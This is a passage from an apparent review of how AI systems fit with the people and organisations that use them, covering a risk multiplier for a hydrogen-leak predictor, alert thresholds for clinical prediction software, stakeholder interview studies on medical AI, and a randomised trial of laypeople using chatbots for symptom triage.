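Flehmig and colleagues apply the idea to bunkering (fuelling a ship) with liquid hydrogen. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, and it can burn once it makes up about 4% of the air. When sensors detect that concentration, an emergency shutdown stops the operation automatically. The shutdown is expensive, and it is the last barrier before a possible explosion. In the case study, an AI system predicts whether the gas will exceed the shutdown limit within 200 seconds, which gives control-room operators time to prevent it.

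The study compares two designs. The naive design has the AI system and a voting mechanism, but no other safeguards. The safeguarded design adds a monitor, which watches the AI system for unusual behaviour, and an input guard, which checks the sensor data before the AI system uses it.

An event tree sets out what can follow a leak. The AI system either predicts the danger or misses it. If it warns the operators, they may prevent the build-up. If they fail, or never get a warning, the shutdown may still work. In a conventional analysis, the two safeguards mean fewer missed leaks and therefore less risk.

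Flehmig and colleagues argue that this does not follow. If nobody explains the monitor to the operators, the system becomes less transparent. Operators also have more to keep track of, so they need more skill. Someone must decide in advance whose judgement prevails when the monitor, the AI system and an experienced operator disagree, which takes new procedures and training. Without all this, the safeguards could make operators slower or less likely to act on a correct warning.

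The argument is plausible, but the case is entirely qualitative. Flehmig and colleagues assign no STA value to either design, so the case shows how a safeguard could backfire but does not establish that this one would. They say that the case is not a formal validation.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin's later paper, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), gives figures for the technology alone. Their model estimates the size of a compressed hydrogen leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, then predicts how the gas will spread and how uncertain each prediction is. They tested it on recorded and simulated releases in a channel 5.8 metres long. With both stages running together, the predicted concentration was wrong by about 2.5 percentage points on average, a large error when the danger begins at 4%. The model also severely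 underestimated the largest leaks, because the training data contained few of them.

Ranges meant to contain 95% of the measurements contained 99%, so the stated uncertainty was, if anything, too cautious. The ranges help only operators who know what they mean. Flehmig and colleagues recommend involving operators in development or, alternatively, training them or having the system flag unreliable predictions. The tests measured the forecasts but not how operators would use them.

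### When a safeguard stops paying for itself

A calculation with invented numbers shows how STA could change a decision. Suppose all accidents are equally harmful, and engineers predict 2.0 per 1,000 bunkering operations with the naive design and 1.4 once the port adds a monitor. Before the change, the staff know the system well and STA is 0.90. Afterwards, poorly trained staff struggle with the monitor's messages, and STA rises to 1.35.

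- Without the monitor, the adjusted risk is 0.90 × 2.0 = 1.80.
- With it, the adjusted risk is 1.35 × 1.4 = 1.89.

The monitor cuts the predicted accident frequency by 30%, yet the adjusted risk rises by 5%.

The break-even condition follows directly. Call the old values STA₀ and f₀, and the new ones STA₁ and f₁. The safeguard reduces the adjusted risk only if STA₁ × f₁ is less than STA₀ × f₀, or equivalently if

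STA₁ / STA₀ < f₀ / f₁

f₀ / f₁ is 2.0 / 1.4, or about 1.43, so the port can tolerate a rise in STA of up to 43%, from 0.90 to about 1.29, but the actual rise was 50%. If better training brought STA down to 1.20, the adjusted risk would be 1.68, and the monitor would be worth having.

However, a small change in the STA score would reverse the verdict. An assessor who put the new STA at 1.25 instead of 1.35 would get an adjusted risk of 1.75 and approve the monitor. Nobody has shown that assessors can measure STA precisely enough to tell these two values apart.

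### Problems with the variable

The model's biggest gap is that Flehmig and colleagues do not specify the function that combines the three components. Suppose a port scores 0.6 for technology, 1.2 for its operators and 0.6 for its organisation. The average is 0.8, which would indicate a good fit, but a value below 1 is supposed to require all three components to be good, so a simple average can't be right. Taking the worst score, 1.2, meets that requirement, but then the port's safety culture could deteriorate and move its organisation score from 0.6 to 1.1 without changing STA. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to weight the components, and that the data and expertise needed to score them may be hard to find.

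Because STA has an upper limit of 2, a port that starts at 0.90 can increase its STA by a factor of at most 2.2. Any safeguard that cuts the predicted accident frequency by more than about 55% will therefore pass the test, however badly the staff understand it.

A single multiplier also changes every scenario by the same proportion, but operators' training matters much more when the AI system gives a warning that someone has to act on than when the system misses the leak and the outcome depends on the automatic shutdown.

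The most serious objection is that STA may count human error twice. Human reliability analysis, the branch of risk assessment that estimates how often people make mistakes, already multiplies a task's basic error rate by factors for conditions such as stress, time pressure, inexperience, poor training or poor procedures. Suppose well-trained operators miss one warning in 100, and the factor for poor training is 3. Poorly trained operators would then be expected to miss three in 100. Multiplying by an STA of 1.35 because of the same poor training would raise the figure to about four.

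In the worked example too, the adjustment makes sense only if the engineers assumed competent staff when they arrived at 1.4 accidents per 1,000 operations. If 1.4 is the rate the port records after installing the monitor, it already includes the effects of poor training, and the figure of 1.89 has no clear meaning.

An ordinary event tree can represent the same problem. Suppose 100 leaks would reach the flammable limit if nobody acted. In the naive design, the AI system warns of 80 and the operators successfully deal with 90% of those, or 72, leaving 28 for the emergency shutdown. The safeguards raise the number of warnings to 90, but the confused operators now deal with only 70% of them, or 63, leaving 37. To break even, the operators would have to deal with 80% of the warnings. A port could check in drills whether they reach that figure, which makes it more useful than a score for harmony.

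Some earlier risk equations also included organisational factors. A 2009 paper, *Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical systems*, set out to include them as underlying causes of accidents. Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues (2019) continued this research in *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors*, with a framework called Socio-Technical Risk Analysis. The multiplier also has a precedent. In API 581, a method for planning inspections of industrial equipment, the probability of failure includes a "management systems factor", according to Cenosco's software manual, *RBI 581 Overview*. This factor plays much the same role, though it reflects how well a company runs its maintenance programme rather than how well operators work with AI. Flehmig and colleagues describe their literature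 review as targeted and not exhaustive.

### What can be said for it

The best reply to the charge of double counting is that human reliability analysis leaves something out. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) criticises the standard methods because they model a single operator and treat stress and experience as fixed multipliers, although in a real control room these conditions change and affect one another during an event. *NuHF Claw* (2026) similarly argues that the fixed multipliers in the SPAR-H method do not adequately capture errors caused by the screens in nuclear plants' digital control rooms. STA could represent what these methods miss. For example, a competent operator may gradually stop checking an AI system because it is nearly always right, a change that neither the operator's skill nor the system's error rate would reveal.

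The reply works only for a narrower variable than the one Flehmig and colleagues propose. Their human component includes competence, which human reliability analysis already covers, so they would have to remove competence from either that component or the error rates.

They also concede that the traditional equation can capture socio-technical attributes as "latent variables" inside the likelihoods, but they worry that analysts will then neglect those attributes. This is a modest but reasonable case for STA, because a team that has to write down a value for it must at least ask whether anyone has trained the operators. STA is therefore useful as a checklist item, though nobody can measure it yet.

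### Deriving an alert threshold

Flehmig and colleagues define STA partly as the degree to which the AI system, the operators and the organisation share an objective. This definition makes it hard to account for LaCroix's principals axis, the question of whose aims count. A simpler model from medicine addresses that question more directly.

The hospital software that predicts which patients will get worse overnight gives each patient a probability, p. Someone has to decide how high p must be before the software alerts a nurse. Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a missed case, each measured against making the right decision for that patient.

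If the software sends an alert, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it stays silent, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is pM. An alert is therefore the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, so the software should send an alert when p is above the threshold

t = F / (F + M)

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1/20, or 0.05. If it is four times as bad, t is 1/5, or 0.20. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient, and notes that the relative weight of the two mistakes is typically subjective and varies among clinicians and patients.

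In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) show where such differences come from, using the example of a man whose blood test suggests he may have prostate cancer. He has to decide whether to have a biopsy, which is painful and can cause a serious infection. A doctor who recommends a biopsy at a risk of 10% or more is in effect treating a missed aggressive cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A younger man with children at school may want a lower threshold, and an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may want a higher one. The two men can disagree about the biopsy even if they accept the same estimate of the risk.

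### One accurate model, two stakeholders

Another invented example shows how much the threshold can matter. Over some weeks, the overnight software assesses 1,000 patients and puts 700 at a risk of 2%, 200 at 10% and 100 at 40%. These estimates are exactly right, so 14, 20 and 40 patients in the three groups get worse.

With a threshold of 0.05, the software sends alerts for 300 patients. It catches 60 of the 74 who get worse, and 240 alerts are false. With a threshold of 0.20, it sends only 100 alerts, of which 60 are false, but it misses 34 patients. Suppose the patients consider a missed case as bad as 19 false alarms, while the ward manager, who worries about exhausted nurses, considers it as bad as four. The table shows how bad the mistakes are in total by the patients' weighting and by the manager's, with one false alarm as the unit.

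| Whose judgement | No alerts | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (M = 19F) | 1,406 | 506 | 706 |
| Ward manager (M = 4F) | 296 | 296 | 196 |

The patients are better off with the lower threshold and the manager with the higher one. By the manager's standard, software set to suit the patients is exactly as good as no software. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the general rule that acting on a model's positive results is better than never acting only if the proportion of those results that are correct exceeds the decision threshold. Here, 60 of the 300 alerts are correct, which is 20%, exactly the manager's threshold.

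The two sides disagree only about the 200 patients in the middle group. Sending alerts for them catches 20 more cases but adds 180 false alarms, or nine for each case. One side would accept up to 19 false alarms per case, and the other would accept only four. The probabilities are already correct, so making them more accurate would not resolve the disagreement. A model that could separate the patients in this group who will get worse from those who won't would help both sides.

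The threshold also relies on accurate probabilities. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The model would still rank patients in the same order, so it would score just as well on a common measure of accuracy. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4% and would probably refuse a biopsy.

### Who should set the threshold?

The formula turns a vague conflict of interests into a design decision about where to set the threshold. A manufacturer that ships software with a fixed threshold has made that decision, even if nobody there considered how much a missed case matters. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, call such built-in thresholds ethically problematic because patients differ in how they feel about the two kinds of mistake.

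One alternative is to show the probability and let the doctor and patient choose. This works better for a biopsy, which the patient has time to discuss, than for an overnight alert, when the patient is asleep. Where a hospital needs a common threshold, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends choosing it in advance with clinical experts and patient focus groups, and perhaps considering a range, since one value is unlikely to suit everyone. Developers can help by publishing the consequences of several thresholds. For instance, *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports them per 1,000 patients at thresholds from 5% to 30%.

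The formula cannot determine F and M. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes several ways to set a treatment threshold, such as calculating it from published costs and benefits or inferring it from clinicians' decisions on sample cases. It finds no consensus on the best method. The choice of method can easily favour one side, because a threshold inferred from clinicians' decisions may reflect their priorities more than their patients'.

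The formula also doesn't show how to combine different people's answers. The hospital might try to split the difference between the patients and the ward manager by averaging either their thresholds or their cost ratios. Both compromises sound fair, and the mathematics doesn't favour either, but they lead to opposite results. Averaging the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20 gives 0.125, so the software would send no alerts for the middle group, and the manager would get everything she wanted. Averaging the cost ratios of 19 and 4 gives 11.5, which means a threshold of 0.08, so the software would send alerts for the whole middle group, as the patients wanted.

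The harm from each error may not stay fixed either. The formula handles each patient separately, as though the two-hundredth false alarm of the month did no more harm than the first. In practice, nurses who get many false alarms may stop responding to real ones. Suppose every alert interrupts a nurse, but nurses act on only a fraction, r, of the correct ones. A correct alert then prevents only rM of harm on average, so the threshold becomes F / (F + rM). With M at 19 times F and r at one half, the threshold rises from 0.05 to about 0.095. To work out the best threshold, a hospital therefore needs to know how its nurses respond to alerts, as well as the model and the patients' values. The nurses' response may in turn depend on the threshold the hospital chooses.

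## Reviews and interviews: whose requirements research and practice take into account

To learn how people weigh missed cases against false alarms, a hospital has to ask them, and the answer depends on whom it asks. Reviews of published work show whose judgements researchers rely on when they try to align AI systems. Interviews show what clinicians, managers, developers and patients want from these systems, and where their wishes conflict.

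### What researchers align models to

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined how researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, decide what counts as socially desirable behaviour. They began with 37,260 entries from 2022 to August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers in the field, and narrowed them down in stages:

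- 34,135 entries had an abstract in English, and 1,089 of these matched at least two of seven search terms, such as "value", "moral" and "feedback".
- Software sorted the 1,089 papers into 20 topics. Dönmez and Falenska discarded ten topics that were mainly about something else, such as machine translation, which left 790 papers.
- Three master's students read the titles and abstracts of all 790. They judged that 497 were about alignment and that 291 of those had a social side. Ten of the 291 dealt with more than text, and removing them left 281.

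Only four abstracts in the archive contained the stem "sociotech", so most of the 281 papers count as socio-technical because the students classified them that way. The students practised on 100 papers before working individually. By the second half of the practice they agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.80 on whether a paper was about alignment and 0.73 on whether it had a social side.

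Dönmez and Falenska then described the papers along four dimensions. Suppose a hospital wants an LLM to write letters that explain test results to patients.

- The alignment target is the desired behaviour. Here, the letters should state bad news clearly without causing needless alarm.
- The normative concept is whatever makes that behaviour desirable, such as patients' preferences or a doctor's duty to be honest.
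- The methodology is how developers train and test the model. They might ask patients to rate sample letters.
- The theoretical framework is the justification for these choices. It should explain, for instance, why ratings from healthy volunteers would reveal what a frightened patient needs.

A paper could have several labels for its alignment target. The most common was "underspecified", which the students gave to 69 papers, about a quarter of the total. Safety came next with 62, followed by culture (33), social and demographic factors (32), personalisation (31), morals and ethics (26), factual accuracy (22), bias and fairness (19), and values (15).

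The figure of 69 probably overstates the problem, because the students saw only titles and abstracts, and some papers may have named their target later in the text. Better evidence comes from the closer reading, in which Dönmez and Falenska read all 66 papers whose main topic was values, morals or culture, and a selection of the rest. Some papers defined their concepts carefully and measured them with established questionnaires. Others used "values" for almost anything a method could measure or optimise, including raters' preferences, lists of rules and patterns inside the model.

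The papers also often left unclear whose judgements counted. The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as optimising for preferences and usually used people's ratings as a proxy for their values without explaining why. Safety papers often took their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suited a different population. A hospital that buys a model "aligned with human values" may therefore get one that reflects the preferences of paid raters who have never been seriously ill.

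These counts provide little information about medical AI because they come from one archive and one field, and one of the ten discarded topics covered 22 papers on medical and clinical uses of LLMs.

### Values, norms and moral judgments

Dönmez and Falenska want researchers to stop using "values", "norms" and "morals" interchangeably. The differences are easy to see with AI systems that record sound and video while staff resuscitate a child, a case De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Who Is in the Room?*

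A value is a broad goal that people hold across situations. Guidelines for family-centred intensive care, for example, emphasise family presence and shared decisions. Parents who value being involved will want to be involved in a clinic as much as in an emergency.

A norm is an expectation about how people in a given role should behave in a given setting, and others enforce it by approving or disapproving. When staff resuscitate a child, they treat the child first and usually leave discussion of consent until the child is stable. Leaving that discussion until after a planned operation would be a serious breach.

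A moral judgment is a judgment that something is right or wrong, and it carries more force than most everyday norms. For example, someone may think it wrong to train a commercial AI system on footage of a three-year-old who had no chance to object, even if the hospital's rules allow it.

A developer who confuses these can easily collect the wrong evidence. In one study that De Masi and colleagues cite, researchers recorded 3.75 hand-hygiene events an hour when clinicians were being watched and 1.48 when they were not. The clinicians presumably valued hygiene in both cases, but their behaviour depended partly on whether anyone was watching. A model that learns good practice from recordings may therefore learn how staff behave on camera. Moral judgments are harder to trade off than preferences. Parents who think a use of the footage is wrong, for example, are unlikely to accept better documentation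 in exchange.

Dönmez and Falenska suggest building systems in layers. A fixed base layer would rule out things like serious harm, deception and coercion. Local norms would form the next layer, and individual preferences would apply within the limits of both. This is a sensible way to organise the choices, though they acknowledge that social science can't determine which values should govern a system.

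### Nine studies out of 819

Medicine has its own literature on building values into technology. In value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, designers identify the values at stake, study the people who hold them, and shape the technology to support those values. Long, Novak and Walsh (2025), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, searched the medical database PubMed for work from 2022 to January 2024 that combined AI, design and values. They found 819 articles, considered 70 in full and kept nine. They accepted studies that used parts of the method without naming it.

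De Masi and colleagues cite these numbers as evidence that healthcare AI rarely uses such methods. That is probably true, but nine out of 819 doesn't measure how rarely, because a search for words like "value" and "design" returns many irrelevant articles, and Long and colleagues also excluded systematic reviews. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a search of a broader database for abstracts containing the exact phrase "value sensitive design", which returned 474 studies from 2000 to 2024, before any screening for AI. The method is therefore reasonably well known but seldom applied to medical AI. There is a similar shortage in cancer research. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* (2026) covers 40 studies, only two of which explicitly used AI or data-driven methods.

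Most of the nine studies dealt with values that matter to an individual user or professional, above all trust and autonomy. Few considered the organisation or society. One exception surveyed 170 employees of a Swiss insurance company about software that monitors stress at work, and another examined a sexual health chatbot for young people in India. Six of the nine identified values, but only two went as far as a prototype.

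One of the nine shows what the approach can achieve. Cagliero and colleagues (2023) studied software that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that clinicians can discuss future care with them in time. They consulted 17 people and found five conflicts between the values of patients, clinicians and designers, including one over who should see the prediction. In response, the design team considered other workflows and made clear that the prediction was only for identifying patients who needed this conversation.

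Long and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet recommend value-sensitive design for wide use in healthcare AI. This caution is justified, given nine studies that differ so much in subject and method.

### Five groups, unequally heard

In *Stakeholder Perspectives of Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, Hogg, Al-Zubaidy and colleagues (2023) compiled the broadest collection of people's views on medical AI. They screened 4,437 articles published from 2014 to April 2021 and kept 111 qualitative studies from 23 countries. They took 1,721 excerpts from these studies and assigned each to the group whose view it expressed.

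| Group | Share of excerpts | Typical concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 70% | Whether a tool makes sense in their own practice, disruption, changed relationships with patients and colleagues |
| Patients, carers and the public | 11.4% | Access to human clinicians, a say in decisions |
| Developers | 7.7% | Understanding clinical needs, access to data, adapting tools to each site |
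| Managers and leaders | 7.5% | Staff time, resources, winning over users early |
| Regulators and policy makers | 3.4% | Monitoring tools after deployment, deciding who is accountable |

Carers supplied only six excerpts, too few for them to be a separate group. The shares measure amounts of text rather than numbers of people, and some excerpts are researchers' summaries instead of quotations. People also often described the interests of another group, as when a health professional explained how patients would benefit from receiving reliable information.

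The collection is now partly dated, because the search ended before current chatbots existed and about 60% of the studies concerned software that follows rules written by experts. Only half of the studies concerned tools in clinical use. Hogg and colleagues found that most of the same factors mattered for both rule-based systems and systems that learn from data, but that intellectual property, regulation and social attitudes needed separate study.

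The first of two newer interview studies, *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026), reports on CAIDX, a European project on AI for diagnosis. Between November 2023 and April 2024, the project's researchers interviewed 55 people at five sites in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. They included clinicians, managers, developers, suppliers, lawyers and IT staff. Only the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock in Germany were formally analysed, by one researcher who labelled passages by theme. The other sites then compared the results with notes from their own interviews.

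For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one developer of medical AI, mostly in Sweden, and looked for patterns across the transcripts. Most interviewees were using, introducing or evaluating AI, so they could speak from experience more often than participants in the older studies.

Neither study lists patients among its interviewees, although other research shows that patients have concerns about AI. In *AI in Neurological Health Care* (2026), patients and members of the public in Ireland supported using AI to inform clinical decisions, but worried about their privacy and doubted that the Irish health system was ready. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (2026), a review of public opinion studies, found that ten studies (24%) linked trust to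 accuracy and usefulness, and six (15%) reported worries about losing human contact. Hospital staff might raise these concerns on patients' behalf, but they also have their own interests.

### Who is responsible for checking?

Responsibility for errors was contentious in the older studies. Physicians in one study would not accept criminal responsibility for a mistake made by an AI tool. Suppliers of medical software argued that they should not be liable because they did not practise medicine. Some health professionals feared being accused of negligence for *not* using AI.

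The cancer specialists were much calmer. Most of those who spoke to Khumalo and Alaqra thought the clinician makes the final decision and is responsible for it. One said a wrong interpretation is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI". The specialists worked mainly with images, which a radiologist can examine independently.

A radiologist in Rostock told the CAIDX researchers that there was no time to check certified tools and that someone responsible had presumably checked "every icon that lands on my desktop". Goerss and colleagues call this a dangerous gap because they think current certification suits AI poorly and leaves quality control to users. They conducted the interviews before the EU's AI Act, which they say defines responsibilities more clearly.

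These attitudes are compatible because they concern different kinds of checking. A radiologist can take full responsibility for each scan and still assume that someone else has tested the tool as a whole. But if the tool misses slightly more cancers in one group of patients, someone can discover this only by comparing results across many patients, and clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers can each believe that this is someone else's job.

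### Whose time does the software save?

Goerss and colleagues found that hospitals' efforts to protect clinicians' time sometimes keep clinicians out of early decisions about AI, and the hospitals then buy tools that don't meet everyday needs. Inviting clinicians doesn't ensure that the eventual users take part. A company director complained that head physicians and researchers come to discussions about AI, but the emergency room staff who would use it every day do not.

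Khumalo and Alaqra heard of radiologists who resisted a tool because nobody had told them about it early on, although other institutions had accepted the same tool. This resembles what happened in the Durham coal mines, but the evidence comes from an interview rather than a measured comparison. Most interviewees wanted clinicians involved from the design stage, though one thought they should join only once the software worked reasonably well.

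The groups also disagree about who should adapt. Clinicians in the CAIDX interviews wanted stable tools that fit their routines, while IT staff and suppliers were used to constant updates. The head of IT at one hospital complained that physicians did not take the time to train speech recognition software to their own voices. Physicians said that developers left out very basic things.

The sharpest conflict may be over how to use the time a successful tool saves. A urologist in the CAIDX study hoped to spend it with patients. A researcher planned to win over the commercial director partly by showing how many more patients the hospital could treat. In the cancer study, one interviewee said that physicians love a tool that saves them hours because they can "take another patient". Both uses are reasonable, but the hospital cannot use the same hour for both. Patients who worry about losing human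 contact have a strong interest in that choice, but they were not asked about it in these studies.

Several cancer specialists feared that younger colleagues would lose skills, or never acquire them, if AI did the routine work. They suggested that clinicians regularly do some of this work without AI. This practice would take up part of the time that the hospital bought the software to save.

### One requirement, several meanings

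People may use the same word, such as "explainability", and need different things. Some of the cancer specialists wanted to know how a model reached its conclusion, while others were satisfied if it performed well and an expert reviewed its output. Much depended on the task. A radiologist can look at the same image as the software and disagree with it. When the software predicts future illness, the clinician has nothing comparable to look at and may need to know the reasons for the prediction to choose a treatment.

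Individuals can also want things that are hard to combine. In one of the nine studies that Long and colleagues reviewed, thirteen Dutch obstetricians wanted AI to find patterns beyond human ability and also to explain them. They wanted a model to consider as many factors as possible, yet thought that only humans should weigh some of them. A designer who wrote down only "the system must be explainable" would miss how hard these wishes are to combine.

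### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are good at finding needs that nobody thought to measure. One concern in the cancer study was that replacing administrative staff would also remove the small ways they helped clinicians, which would not appear in their job descriptions. Interviews also reveal conflicts early, when a hospital can still change its plans, and show which words the groups understand differently. Turning these findings into testable requirements takes further work.

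Interview studies are poor at showing how common a view is. Khumalo and Alaqra approached 135 people to get 19 interviews, and acknowledge that people interested in AI may have been more willing to take part. CAIDX recruited by word of mouth, and Goerss and colleagues suspect that enthusiasts were overrepresented. Goerss and colleagues also interviewed fewer nurses than physicians. Studies are also hard to compare because researchers often report selectively on whom they involved and how much influence those people had, according to *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a review of how clinical staff take part in developing AI tools.

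Interviews also cannot establish that meeting a stated need improves outcomes. The cancer specialists said that AI reduced their workload and the number of patients who had to return for further tests. But Goerss and colleagues cite recent studies of breast screening in which AI found more cancers and also raised more false alarms. Radiologists spent less time on each mammogram, but their total workload rose because they had to check the false alarms. Both accounts could be right if they describe different tools or hospitals. Or a radiologist may notice the faster readings more than the extra checks, which a colleague may have to do.

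The same caution applies to the popular advice to involve clinicians early. One interviewee had seen early involvement make colleagues more positive about software, but admitted to having no specific evidence. Even if early involvement makes clinicians like a tool more, the tool may still lead them to overlook cancers. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it.

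## Controlled studies: what happens when people use a capable medical AI

When people are randomly assigned to work with or without an AI tool, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so a clear difference in their results is probably due to the tool. Researchers have run large studies of this kind with members of the public in the UK and with clinicians in Kenya. In both countries, the model's advice was better than the decisions people made with it.

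### Asking a chatbot what is wrong

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms at home. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends.

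Participants chose which service they needed from five options, ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the four doctors' combined list.

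The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, another used one based on Llama 3, and a third used one based on Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

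When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right service in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% shows how much of the models' ability went unused. Judging whether the chatbots helped requires a comparison with the control group, whose members had a search engine. They did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing a service. They were better at naming the conditions they were supposed to have, even though the chatbots could nearly always have identified these. Their odds of naming a condition correctly (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' odds.

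### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see roughly where the models' knowledge disappeared.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model read the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| When the model talked to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
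| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, of about 26 percentage points on average, happened during the conversation. The researchers closely read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

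The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In another, a model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency line, although the participants lived in the UK.

Two participants with the headache scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The model was right to take that detail seriously. It failed in the first conversation, where the symptoms were already alarming and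 it did not find out how the headache had started.

The second loss, between the conversation and the final answer, was larger. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of the conversations, but participants included one in their final answer in only about half of those cases. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the chatbot's suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

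Some of this second loss comes from the scoring, which did not penalize wrong conditions. A participant who copied out every condition the chatbot had mentioned would therefore have scored as well as the chatbot. Many people probably wrote down only the explanation they found most likely, which is reasonable. But the control group was scored the same way, so the scoring does not explain why chatbot users did worse.

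In the transcripts and comments, several participants mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, which limited how useful the chatbot's replies could be. One participant trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. A few noticed a mistake and steered the conversation back to the right answer, so people without medical training can sometimes correct a model.

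Participants who used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. A hospital that judged a chatbot by its users' satisfaction would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether it helped them.

### Why tests without people missed the problem

Developers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. They named conditions more accurately than the people using them for every combination of model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

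The exam scores were largely unrelated to users' results, so they did not show which topics people would struggle with. This is a more serious problem than a test that always gives scores 40 points too high, because a developer could subtract the 40 points. An exam question describes the patient fully, in an order the examiner has chosen, and offers a short list of answers, so it removes both steps at which participants lost information.

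Simulated patients only partly reproduced the results of real participants. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and let it consult each of the chatbots, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so the simulation reproduced part of the loss, but it did not reproduce the differences between scenarios. Simulated results were unrelated to real ones for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing a service. In scenarios where simulated patients did ten percentage points better at choosing a service, real people did only two or three points better.

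The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one. This is probably because one model, given the same text ten times, tends to pick out the same details and react to advice the same way. Real people notice different symptoms, have different worries, and stop asking at different points.

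OpenAI's HealthBench has a similar limitation, because nobody has to decide whether to go to hospital on the strength of the model's answer.

The UK participants were not ill, which limits what the experiment can show about patients. Someone in pain knows where it hurts without having to read a description, and may take more care over the decision. But fear could also make people worse at describing symptoms or weighing advice. The scenarios covered common conditions that many participants would have recognised or could easily look up, and a chatbot might have a greater advantage over a search engine for rare ones. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups trustworthy within those limits.

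### Would newer models do better?

All three models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would help users or only widen the gap between a model's medical knowledge and what people get from it. More medical knowledge can't help much by itself on these scenarios, since the old models already identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. An improvement would have to come from models that ask better questions and explain their conclusions more clearly.

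*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) focuses on what it calls the "preformulation gap", the difference between what patients first say and the information a model needs. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history alone matched the final one in 66 cases. The paper describes tests of models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short instruction about how to start a consultation. The tests check, for example, whether a model asks key questions before giving advice and whether it corrects an unsafe plan. These are the right behaviours to test, but the paper relies on Bean and colleagues' results for evidence about patients' decisions.

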